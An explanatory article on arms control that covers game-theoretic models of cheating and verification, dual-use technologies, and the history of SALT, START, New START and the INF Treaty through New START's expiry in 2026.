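# Arms control and international norms for nuclear weapons, biotechnology and AI

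## What arms control is and when states keep to it

In arms control, rivals agree to limit the number, type, testing, spread or use of weapons. They usually still prepare to fight each other. The United States and the Soviet Union used arms control mostly for nuclear weapons. Other agreements cover biological and chemical weapons, and governments have begun to discuss rules for artificial intelligence (AI).

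Disarmament means reducing weapons or getting rid of them. A state can do that alone, but arms control takes at least two states, and the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* calls unilateral arms control an oxymoron. An arms control agreement may also leave arsenals as large as before, a possibility the economist Thomas Schelling allowed for in his 1961 article *The Future of Arms Control*. Two states could agree, for example, to replace missiles that are easy to destroy on the ground with missiles on submarines. They would own as many warheads as before, but would no longer feel pressed to fire first for fear of losing them. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (2005) similarly described measures against surprise attack as a way for a state to improve its own military position by working with its enemy.

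Schelling and Morton Halperin set out the standard aims of arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) describes the book's definition as the most widely used. Schelling and Halperin argued that even enemies share an interest in making war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. These aims can conflict, as with the submarines in the example above, which cost far more than the missiles they replace. States also negotiate for less cooperative reasons. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), John Maurer lists the main purposes of negotiation as disarmament, stability and advantage. He finds that policymakers have usually pursued several at once, as the Nixon administration did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

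### Treaties, political commitments and norms

A treaty binds its parties under international law. One example was New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. A political commitment is a public promise by governments that is not legally binding. Governments can often make one without a legislature's approval, and they can drop it just as easily.

A norm is a shared expectation of how states or scientists should behave, whether or not a law states it. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although the nuclear-armed states have never accepted a treaty that forbids all use of them. Norms and treaties can also support each other. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but it gives governments an agreed text to cite when they accuse another state of breaking the ban.

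### From talks to enforcement

Agreements tend to develop in stages, though states skip some stages and get stuck at others. Dialogue comes first, often followed by confidence-building measures, such as exchanges of information or notifications, that lower suspicion without limiting weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, began talks on strategic weapons in 1969. In September 1971 they signed one agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war and another to improve the "hot line" between their capitals. Neither agreement limited weapons, but the two governments agreed to limits on missiles the following year.

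Verification means collecting and assessing evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Some of the evidence comes from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other tools for collecting information remotely. Some comes from on-site inspection, in which the other party or an international body sends inspectors to a place the agreement covers.

Enforcement is the last stage and usually the weakest. No court or police force can compel a great power to comply, so enforcement falls to the states that a violation harms. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, divided the possible consequences into the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without an agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration. If the injured country only restores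 that situation, the violator has risked rather little, because it ends up about where it would have been had it never signed.

### Why rivals fail to agree when both would gain

Suppose two states are each deciding whether to build a new missile. Each would most like to be the only one with the missile and least like to be the only one without it, but both would rather save the money than have both build. If neither can see what the other is doing, each does better by building, whatever it expects the other to do. Both then pay for missiles that give neither an advantage. A promise not to build changes nothing unless each state can find out that the other is breaking it, and can respond.

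Military spending was about 2.2% of world output in 2016, according to the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They compare arming with war because both are expensive ways to settle a dispute that the two sides could in principle settle on the same terms by bargaining.

Even willing negotiators can struggle to define an equal limit, because rivals rarely own the same mix of forces. Paul Nitze led the US delegation when talks on intermediate-range missiles opened in 1981. In his December 1987 speech *Beyond the Summit*, he warned that counting rules could make an apparently equal agreement very unequal if they undercounted the systems that one side mainly owned and overcounted those that the other side favoured.

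### When cheating pays

A simple test captures the decision a state faces once it has signed. Let p be the chance that the other side detects a violation, G the gain from cheating undetected and L the loss if caught. Cheating pays only if

(1 − p) × G > p × L

The left side is the expected gain and the right side is the expected loss. The two are equal when p = G / (G + L). If G = 10 and L = 40, then p = 10/50, so any chance of detection above 20% deters cheating. At 10%, the cheater expects to gain 9 and lose 4; at 30%, it expects to gain 7 and lose 12. Verification can therefore be far from perfect and still work, provided that the penalty is large compared with the gain.

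If the prize grows to 40 and the penalty stays the same, the threshold rises to 50%, so the level of a limit matters as well as the type of weapon. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs change the balance of power much more when the other side has none. Mathematicians have built more elaborate versions of the test. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes it as a game in which the inspector looks for a scheme that makes legal behaviour the inspected party's best choice.

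The inequality assumes that detection comes early enough to cancel the gain. *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a "critical time", the longest inspectors can take to discover a violation if the agreement is to serve its purpose. A state caught after that point keeps its gain but still suffers the penalty, so cheating is worthwhile whenever G > p × L. In the example, this raises the threshold only from 20% to 25%. But the penalty is likely to shrink too, because a state that already has the weapon is harder to punish. If L drops below 10, even certain detection no longer deters cheating. Negotiators call this danger "breakout", meaning a rapid move beyond an agreement's limits before others can respond.

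Evidence of a violation is also seldom conclusive. In the 1980s the United States suspected that Soviet underground explosions exceeded the ceiling in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. In *Presidential Report to the Congress*, the physicist Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, recalls that the responsible committee split three to three. Its members disagreed about one number, the correction for the different geology of the American and Soviet test sites. President Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. His successor, George H. W. Bush, withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet site in 1988 had supported the higher correction. Hafemeister thinks politics drove the original finding. He is not a neutral source, since his own department had voted against the finding, but the withdrawal supports his side on the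 technical point. False charges also do harm, because a state that expects punishment even when it complies has less reason to comply.

The victim may also detect a violation and do nothing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US research group, published a critic's charge that Washington is typically reluctant to call out violations and act on them because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Washington made the opposite mistake in the test-ban case, so the charge does not hold everywhere. If the victim responds to a detected violation with probability r, and the cheater otherwise keeps its gain, then p × r replaces p in the test. With G = 10 and L = 40, a victim that responds half the time needs a detection rate above 40%. A victim that responds one time in five cannot deter cheating even if it detects every violation.

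### Effective verification

The United States adopted a standard for how much verification is enough, known as effective verification and associated above all with Nitze. Under the definition he gave the Senate, which Hafemeister reproduces, the United States should be able to detect any militarily significant violation of a treaty's limits "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit of the violation. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added the requirement that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk.

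Nitze applied the standard to the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated US and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. He conceded that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. But it could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing, and without these, a missile was not a usable military force. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered hope of guaranteeing that no missiles were hidden. The United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right on American soil.

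The standard deals directly with late detection, but it depends on a judgement about what is militarily significant, which varies with the weapon. One hidden missile mattered little between countries with thousands of warheads, but one hidden bomb would matter a great deal in a country that had promised to have none. The standard also covers only whether a government can respond, not whether it will.

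### Inspection and military secrets

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control agreements are rare largely because inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating, a concern close to Nitze's reason for refusing unlimited inspection. A visit to check a base for banned missiles, for example, also shows how to attack the base, so states seldom open their territory to inspectors. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why agreements are rare, they argue, because a state that wants to prove its good conduct can let inspectors in. With enough inspectors, the probability of detection, p, approaches 1 and cheating is no longer worthwhile, however large the potential gain.

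They set this out in a model in which one state may arm and the other may respond by attacking it, imposing sanctions or arming in turn. If the second state relies only on its own intelligence, a deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded, and k is the programme's cost for that period. S is the two states' total savings from a deal, which is also the most the cheater can lose. W − V is how much more the cheater values having the new weapons than being caught and punished, and δ discounts future payoffs. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

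Some invented numbers illustrate this. If we ignore δ and set S = 10, k = 1 and W − V = 50, a programme with a one-in-ten chance of success requires τ to be at least 33%. If the chance of success doubles to one in five, τ must be at least 87.5%, so a state has to watch its rival more closely when that rival can arm faster.

Inspections raise τ, but they also require that the inspecting state not learn so much that it would rather attack or start an arms race than keep the deal. There is therefore a minimum level of openness, below which a state gains by cheating, and a maximum, above which the inspected state is unsafe. When the minimum is higher than the maximum, no inspection scheme can satisfy both sides.

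Their starkest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. It most closely guarded Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was encouraging his overthrow. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

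States could check compliance with the naval treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 without admitting inspectors. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could track them. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections, which Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

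These cases make a good argument that the trade-off is real, though they are weaker evidence of how common it is. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of all global arming over two centuries, but the trade-off may explain only part of that spending.

The main objection is that many rivals do not want the same thing. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that the United States seeks to preserve the existing order while its opponents work against it, so better inspections cannot help. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues more mildly that other obstacles to negotiation come before the question of enforcement. Coe and Vaynman reply that a rival's ambitions do not matter if monitoring is sufficient, since any cheating would bring an immediate response. This seems only partly right, because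 in their model the monitoring state obtains restraint by offering better terms on the underlying dispute. If it will not make such an offer, there is no agreement to verify.

### Technologies that resist agreement

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later asked which weapons make the trade-off worse. Almost all technology is dual use to some degree, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so possession alone proves nothing. Vaynman and Volpe distinguish two properties of a technology. The first is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring a deal needs. The second is how widely it has spread through the armed forces and the economy, which determines how many other secrets an inspector might see. They divided 24 technologies into 29 cases because some changed over time.

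| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships, aircraft, artillery: deals with restricted inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: deals possible with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970: almost no deals |

Anti-satellite weapons are especially hard to limit because they are difficult to tell apart from civilian spacecraft, and inspecting them could reveal sensitive information. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to wreck it. When American and Soviet negotiators discussed a ban in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet side repeatedly asked to include the US Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian. Inspections might have settled what each spacecraft could do, but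 the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that disclosing such information could create an unacceptable risk. Vaynman and Volpe expect the same problem with AI, because the difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in its code. They suggest rules on how states use such technologies instead of limits on what they own, and accept that other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

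The Biological Weapons Convention is the awkward case for Vaynman and Volpe's theory. Biotechnology belongs in the group they consider worst for arms control, yet states banned its use for weapons. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention in their favour because, they argue, its verification problems made it a flawed agreement. But this weakens their prediction considerably, from "no agreement" to "no agreement that anyone can check". Governments may sign a ban they cannot verify because they see little use for the weapon or want a norm against it, and neither motive depends on how hard the technology is to inspect.

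## US–Russian limits on strategic nuclear weapons, from SALT to the end of New START

Vaynman and Volpe find that long-range missiles are among the weapons with the fewest obstacles to a deal, and Washington and Moscow limited them by agreement for most of the period from 1972 to 2026. Missile silos are hard to mistake for anything else, and each side can count the other's by satellite, but satellite images cannot show how many warheads are on the missile inside. Successive treaties handled this problem in different ways, and it returned when the last of them, New START, expired on 5 February 2026.

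### From SALT to the Moscow Treaty

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement froze the number of launchers, meaning the silos on land and the tubes in submarines that hold long-range missiles. Both governments could check the freeze by satellite. The freeze did not limit warheads, however, and during the 1970s both sides fitted missiles with several warheads each, so their arsenals kept growing. SALT II set equal ceilings in 1979, but the US Senate never voted on it.

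By the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each had more than 10,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019). The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) set a ceiling of 6,000. Because neither side could see how many warheads a missile carried, they agreed on a number for each type, usually the most that type had carried in tests. Every deployed missile of that type counted as carrying that many, even if it carried fewer, so each side could calculate the other's missile warhead total by counting launchers and multiplying by the agreed numbers.

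START II, signed in 1993, would have eliminated land-based missiles with multiple warheads. It never took effect, and Russia withdrew in 2002, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) recounts. The Moscow Treaty of the same year was much looser than START I. It limited "deployed" warheads without defining the term, so the United States counted bomber weapons stored near its bombers and Russia counted none of its own. Each side had to report its total only once, on the last day of 2012.

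| Treaty | Missiles and bombers | Warheads | How warheads counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | 1,600 | 6,000 | A fixed number for each type |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | No limit | 1,700–2,200 | Each side's own definition |
| New START (2010) | 700 deployed; 800 launchers and bombers in all | 1,550 | The actual number on each missile; one per bomber |

START I expired in December 2009, and its inspections ended. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START four months later. The US Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. Both sides met its limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018.

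### What New START limited

New START's formal title begins *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Article II sets three ceilings for each side:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers
- 800 missile launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not

A missile is deployed when it sits in an operational launcher. If a crew takes it out for maintenance, both the missile and the launcher become non-deployed. Without the third ceiling, of 800, a side could have kept hundreds of empty silos and filled them later from storage. The Obama administration's explanation of the treaty for the Senate, *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, gives this danger of breakout as the reason for the ceiling, which the negotiators added during the talks. The treaty did not limit spare missiles, but each had to stay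 at a declared site or be in transit between two of them. The Arms Control Association notes in *New START at a Glance* that spare missiles matter less when spare launchers are scarce.

A launcher counted toward the treaty limits until its owner destroyed or converted it by an agreed method. Under START I, the owner had to dig out a silo to a depth of eight metres or blow it up to a depth of six. New START also allowed the owner to fill it with rubble or gravel. This mattered to the US Air Force, which had 100 silos that had stood empty for years and still counted.

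Each side chose its own mix of forces within the ceilings. The treaty did not cover stored warheads or shorter-range nuclear weapons, and it did not limit missile defence, although Russia had wanted it to. Russia was especially worried about five silos in California that the United States had converted to hold interceptors, because long-range missiles could have been put back in them. The United States refused to count those five towards the ceilings but agreed to convert no more.

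### Counting warheads

Suppose a country has 400 land missiles with one warhead each, 240 submarine missiles with four each and 60 bombers, which is close to the force the United States planned under New START. The treaty count is

400 × 1 + 240 × 4 + 60 × 1 = 1,420 warheads

on 400 + 240 + 60 = 700 missiles and bombers, so the force is within both limits. If each bomber can carry 16 weapons, however, the real load is

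400 × 1 + 240 × 4 + 60 × 16 = 2,320 warheads,

or 900 more than the treaty count.

New START counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more. Counting the weapons actually aboard would have given zero, because neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day. The Congressional Research Service calls the figure of one arbitrary. The Obama administration also defended the rule on strategic grounds, arguing that bombers are too slow for a surprise first strike and so do less to tempt either side into attacking early. START I had also undercounted bombers, treating an American bomber with long-range cruise missiles as ten warheads although it could carry up to twenty. Nitze's warning about counting rules applies to both treaties, since undercounting bombers favors the side that has more of them.

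The missiles have room to spare as well. Suppose that each land missile can hold three warheads and each submarine missile eight, roughly the capacity of the American Minuteman III and Trident II. Fully loaded, they would carry

400 × 3 + 240 × 8 = 3,120 warheads

instead of 1,360. Their owner could therefore add 1,760 warheads from storage without building a single missile. This is called upload, and it would not have affected the ceilings of 700 and 800 at all. Only the ceiling of 1,550 prevented it.

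START I left less room for upload, the addition of warheads to deployed missiles, because it generally counted each missile as carrying its full capacity, whatever its actual load. New START's count was closer to the forces in service, but it required each side to know how many warheads the other's missiles carried.

### Data, notifications and identifiers

The two governments kept a shared database of the numbers, types, locations and technical features of their weapons, and updated the totals every six months. Between updates, they notified each other of changes. If a missile left its silo, for example, its owner had to tell the other side within five days. The owner also had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory, which gave the other side time to watch for it by satellite. The treaty forbade either side to interfere with the other's satellites or to hide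 weapons from them, although it allowed shelters and normal concealment at missile bases. The two sides could also exchange data from up to five test flights a year.

Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, usually its factory serial number. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* required the owner to apply the identifier and never change it. If a missile was in a launch canister, the same identifier had to appear on the canister, and if the missile was deployed, also on or near its launcher. Each side could then track individual weapons through the database. If a satellite or an inspector found a spare missile somewhere other than its listed location, that was a violation regardless of what the missile was for.

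### How an inspection worked

New START allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten could be Type One inspections, at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers. The other eight were Type Two inspections of places such as storage depots, repair shops and test ranges, where inspectors checked spare weapons or confirmed that the other side had eliminated or converted what it said it had. START I had allowed 28 short-notice inspections, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. The effective drop was smaller because a Type One inspection combined checking a base's declared numbers with counting the warheads on a missile, which had required separate visits under START I.

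A Type One visit by American inspectors to a Russian silo base began with notice to Moscow. A team of up to ten then flew to one of two agreed points of entry, where Russian escorts examined its equipment. Within four hours of landing, the team leader had to name the base in writing. The Russians then had one hour to stop anything large enough to hold a missile from leaving the base, and to restrict the opening of silo doors and work on warheads. If fewer than half the base's deployed missiles were there, the Americans could choose another base or go home without using up one of their ten visits.

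Once the base was chosen, the Russians had 24 hours to bring the team there. In a briefing of no more than an hour, they handed over a written list of how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The team leader chose one missile for the count only after receiving the list.

At the silo, inspectors read the missile's identifier and looked at its front section, where each warhead sits inside a re-entry vehicle, a cone that protects it from heat on the way down. The Russians could cover each cone, as long as the inspectors saw the covers first and could still count what was underneath. If the Russians said an object was a decoy or ballast, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. The count had no time limit. The team then had up to 24 hours for other checks, including one silo declared empty and the base's maintenance facility, unless some members had already done them during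 the count. Only the hosts could take photographs, and they had to take them on request if a question remained unresolved. The two sides then completed a report, and the team left Russia within 24 hours of returning to the point of entry.

The covers hid the warheads' design and revealed only their number, which was a practical answer to Coe and Vaynman's problem of inspectors learning too much. The order of the steps mattered even more, because the hosts had to declare the number of warheads on every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would open.

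The chance of catching a false declaration is easy to estimate. If a cheater has hidden extra warheads on a share f of its missiles, and inspectors open n missiles at random, they catch it with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With ten inspections a year, all at missile bases, the annual chance of detecting a violation is about 10% if one missile in a hundred has extra warheads, 40% if one in twenty does and 65% if one in ten does. One in twenty would be 32 missiles in the force above. Putting four extra warheads on each would give the cheater 128 more warheads, with a 40% risk of exposure every year.

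The inspections were therefore poor at finding a few extra warheads but fairly good at finding a large upload, which is what Nitze's standard of effective verification requires. Edward Warner, who represented the defense secretary in the negotiations, also stressed deterrence. He testified to the Senate that each side would know the other had "a significant capability to uncover discrepancies", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

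### How the treaty broke down

The two countries carried out more than 300 inspections under New START before the COVID-19 pandemic halted them in March 2020, and the inspections never resumed. The treaty was due to expire in February 2021, and its text allowed an extension of no more than five years. Days before the deadline, Presidents Biden and Putin agreed to extend it by the full five years.

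After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States tried to restart inspections. That August, Russia declared all its inspectable sites temporarily exempt. The treaty allowed exemptions, but the negotiators had meant them for rare cases, such as an air base busy with a military operation or a site damaged by a natural disaster. In January 2023 the State Department reported that Russia was not complying with the treaty.

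Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. Article XIV allowed either side to withdraw on three months' notice, but the treaty had no provision for suspension. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, but it refused inspections and stopped providing data. The United States responded over the following months by withholding its own data and most of its notifications. In Ikle's terms, this response was only restoration, since Russia lost access to American information but kept its own forces hidden.

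In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for one more year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea. Moscow says Washington never answered, according to *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, a VietNamNet article based on the Russian broadcaster RT.

### The American case against extension

Much of the American case against New START dates from the debate over its first extension. In May 2019 two senior officials, Andrea Thompson of the State Department and David Trachtenberg of the Defense Department, told the Senate that the treaty might no longer be sufficient. Russia was developing new kinds of long-range weapons that the treaty would not count and adding to its shorter-range nuclear weapons, and China was outside the treaty. The Congressional Research Service reports that other critics thought Russia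 would have reduced its forces with or without a treaty. By 2025 opponents could add that Russia had refused inspections for three years, and that the United States might need more than 1,550 deployed warheads to deter Russia and a growing Chinese force at the same time.

Supporters could point out that the treaty covered some of the new weapons. Russia accepted that its new ten-warhead land-based missile and the Avangard, a manoeuvring glider launched by a missile, would count under the treaty, and it showed the Avangard to American inspectors in November 2019. The treaty let either side raise other new weapons in a joint commission, although Russia maintained that some of them fell outside the treaty's definitions. Supporters could also cite General John Hyten, then commander of US nuclear forces, who valued the treaty for the view it gave of Russian forces and for the predictability of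 its limits, though he too wanted it to cover the new weapons.

Hyten's first argument did not apply to Putin's 2025 offer. The offer kept the treaty's numerical limits but not its inspections or data exchanges, so accepting it would not have restored American insight into Russian forces. It would have been a political commitment rather than a legal extension, because the two governments had already used the five-year extension that the treaty allowed.

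The remaining argument for accepting the offer was that the United States would lose little by a year of restraint. If Russia uploaded extra warheads onto its missiles, the United States could do the same, and both would be free to upload after twelve months anyway. That holds only if Washington would have noticed a Russian upload in time, which is hard to be sure of when the extra warheads are inside silos and submarines. The United States would have given up very little if it did not intend to upload that year, and rather more if it believed it needed extra warheads on missiles quickly because of China. The argument that it would lose little seems to have been the better one in 2025, since the offer was short and either side could have dropped it, but a pause would only have given the two sides more time, without settling how to verify a longer agreement.

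### Since expiry

The treaty ended without a replacement. Two days later, in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, the arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked about a successor. They saw little agreement on what that successor might contain. Trump wanted "a new, improved and modernized" agreement that included China (quoted in Daily Sabah, *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*).

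The six months ended on 5 August with no sign of a successor. That day, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'best' became the enemy of the good", 2026) reported that Washington had declined to hold a dialogue in the current circumstances.

Russian officials appear to have blamed the treaty's end on American plans to load more warheads onto existing missiles. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, told the state news agency Sputnik that Washington had declared itself ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability". Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) gives this as his reason for the treaty's end. The phrase probably refers to stored warheads that the United States could add to its missiles. Washington keeps them as insurance in case Russia adds warheads to its own missiles, but Moscow sees them as preparation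 for an American increase. Gatilov's claim was about American readiness, and is not evidence that the United States had loaded the stored warheads.

By October the Kremlin was pressing for talks again. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the absence of a treaty extremely dangerous and said that negotiations were urgent but would be long and complicated. He also said that the British and French arsenals had to be taken into account, as VietNamNet reported. In November the American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, said that a new treaty including all the nuclear powers was possible, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026). Both ideas would add countries to negotiations that Russia and the United States had not yet started.

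Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a joint declaration, they repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin said that the text set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, had warned that one meeting was unlikely to produce a dramatic breakthrough and could at best begin a process leading to sustained negotiations.

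None of these statements gives a number of deployed warheads, and none of the reports describes an upload by either side. The last full exchange of data dates from September 2022, when the United States declared 1,420 warheads on 659 deployed missiles and bombers and Russia declared 1,549 on 540, one warhead below the limit. Satellites can still show roughly how many silos, submarines and bombers each country has, so a large build-up of launchers would be hard to hide. An upload would be much harder to detect by satellite, and inspectors have not counted the warheads on any missile since 2020.

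## The INF Treaty and the dispute over a Russian missile

On-site inspection of American and Soviet missile bases began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, more than twenty years before New START. The treaty banned the two countries' land-based ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Each side destroyed its missiles on time while the other's inspectors watched. The treaty ended in 2019, after a six-year argument over one type of Russian cruise missile.

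The ban grew out of the Soviet deployment in the 1970s of the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could strike most of NATO's European members. Some of their governments doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend them. In 1979 NATO decided to put 572 American missiles in Western Europe and to offer negotiations at the same time. President Reagan proposed in 1981 that neither side have any such missiles. Soviet negotiators walked out when the American missiles arrived in late 1983, but the talks resumed in 1985, and Mikhail Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban in July 1987.

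### Why a ban was easier to check than a ceiling

Under a ceiling, an inspector who finds a missile still has to work out whether it belongs to the permitted total. Under a ban, one missile is enough to prove a violation. Suppose a state hides 50 missiles, and each has a 2% chance of being spotted in a given year. The chance that the other side spots at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

If the treaty allowed several hundred missiles, the same sighting might mean nothing.

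The INF Treaty set ceilings for its first three years because neither side could destroy all its missiles at once. After 29 months, for example, each side could have only enough intermediate-range missiles to carry 200 warheads. Checking such a limit took a lot of paperwork. The treaty text, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, required each side to list its bases and depots, keep its missiles there, finish any move between them within 25 days and report the move afterwards. Once the missiles were gone, the two sides no longer had a permitted total to check.

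The ban also covered production and flight tests, so the activities that Nitze expected to reveal a hidden missile force could not be passed off as legal. Coe and Vaynman's warning about limits of zero applies less to these missiles than to nuclear bombs, because a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance of power.

The treaty banned missiles by type. If one ground-launched missile could fly to a banned range, every missile of that type was illegal, and so was every launcher of a type that had fired it. An observer with enough evidence about one missile did not need to examine the rest.

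The ban did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, and a state could test those from land if it used a fixed launcher built only for testing. The range of cruise missiles was also hard to measure. The treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance it had flown in a test, but a cruise missile's range as how far it could fly before running out of fuel. A cruise missile can turn in flight or stop well short of its limit, so an observer has to estimate its range from several flights, its weight and the fuel it can hold.

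### Eliminations and inspections

The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988 and gave the two sides three years to eliminate the missiles it covered. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692. The Soviet Union gave up more because it had more, including 654 SS-20s. Each side could get rid of up to 100 missiles by launching them, and could keep the warheads and guidance systems for other uses.

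Inspectors first counted the missiles at the declared sites, then watched their destruction and visited the bases after they closed. Each side could also make 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Inspectors could go only to sites listed under the treaty. For up to three years, each side could also ask the other to open the shelter roofs at a base for longer-range mobile missiles and move the missiles into the open, so that satellites could see them. The side receiving the request had six hours to comply.

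The most unusual inspections took place at two factories. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk assembled a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked like part of a banned one, so American inspectors checked the vehicles that left the plant. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing, a banned American missile. Up to 30 inspectors lived outside each factory's gates, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The monitoring began in July 1988 and ended in May 2001, along with all other inspections under the treaty.

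### The American finding of 2014

Russia began testing a new cruise missile at its Kapustin Yar range in 2008. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the Obama administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Moscow in May 2013 and briefed NATO allies in January 2014. Two senators asked whether officials had kept quiet to protect New START while the Senate was considering it. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, said the delay arose because Russia could legally have been testing a missile for ships or aircraft, and the United States learned only later in the test series that this one was for use on land. Her explanation seems plausible given how the treaty treated tests, though it does not rule out a political motive.

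In July 2014 the State Department published a formal finding that Russia had violated the ban on possessing, producing or testing intermediate-range ground-launched cruise missiles. The department did not name the missile or give its evidence. Outside analysts first suspected the R-500, a cruise missile fired from Russia's Iskander launcher, but American officials later ruled it out. The United States did not publish the missile's Russian name, 9M729, until November 2017.

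A year later the US intelligence chief, Daniel Coats, said in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation* that Russia had tested the missile by flying it well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The long flights would have been legal for a missile meant for ships or aircraft, and the short ones for a short-range land missile. Together, the tests gave Russia a land-based missile that it knew could fly to a banned range.

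The accusation therefore depended on showing that the same missile had flown in both kinds of test. *The Moratorium That Was None*, an analyst's account of the dispute, lists satellite images and telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight, among the likely sources. Analysts outside government cannot check this from open sources. The Diplomat (2018) suggested that the indirect nature of the evidence may partly explain why the Obama administration never released a "smoking gun". Coats said Russia kept demanding details to find out how the United States had detected the violation, so releasing better proof might have made the next violation harder to detect.

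### The treaty's commission and Russia's denials

Under the treaty, either side could require the other to meet in the Special Verification Commission to discuss such disputes. The United States called meetings in November 2016, the first since 2000, and in December 2017. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had inherited treaty obligations from the Soviet Union, also attended the 2016 meeting. American and Russian experts met three times outside the commission between 2014 and 2018. According to the U.S. State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), the United States gave Russia the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and the designation of the launcher's chassis.

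The commission could discuss the evidence and agree on new measures, but it could not impose a ruling on either side. For more than four years Russia denied that the missile existed. After Washington published the missile's name, Moscow acknowledged the 9M729 but said it could not reach 500 kilometres. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said Russia had tested it at its maximum range in September 2017 and it had flown less than 480 kilometres. A single short flight could not prove Russia's claim, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly.

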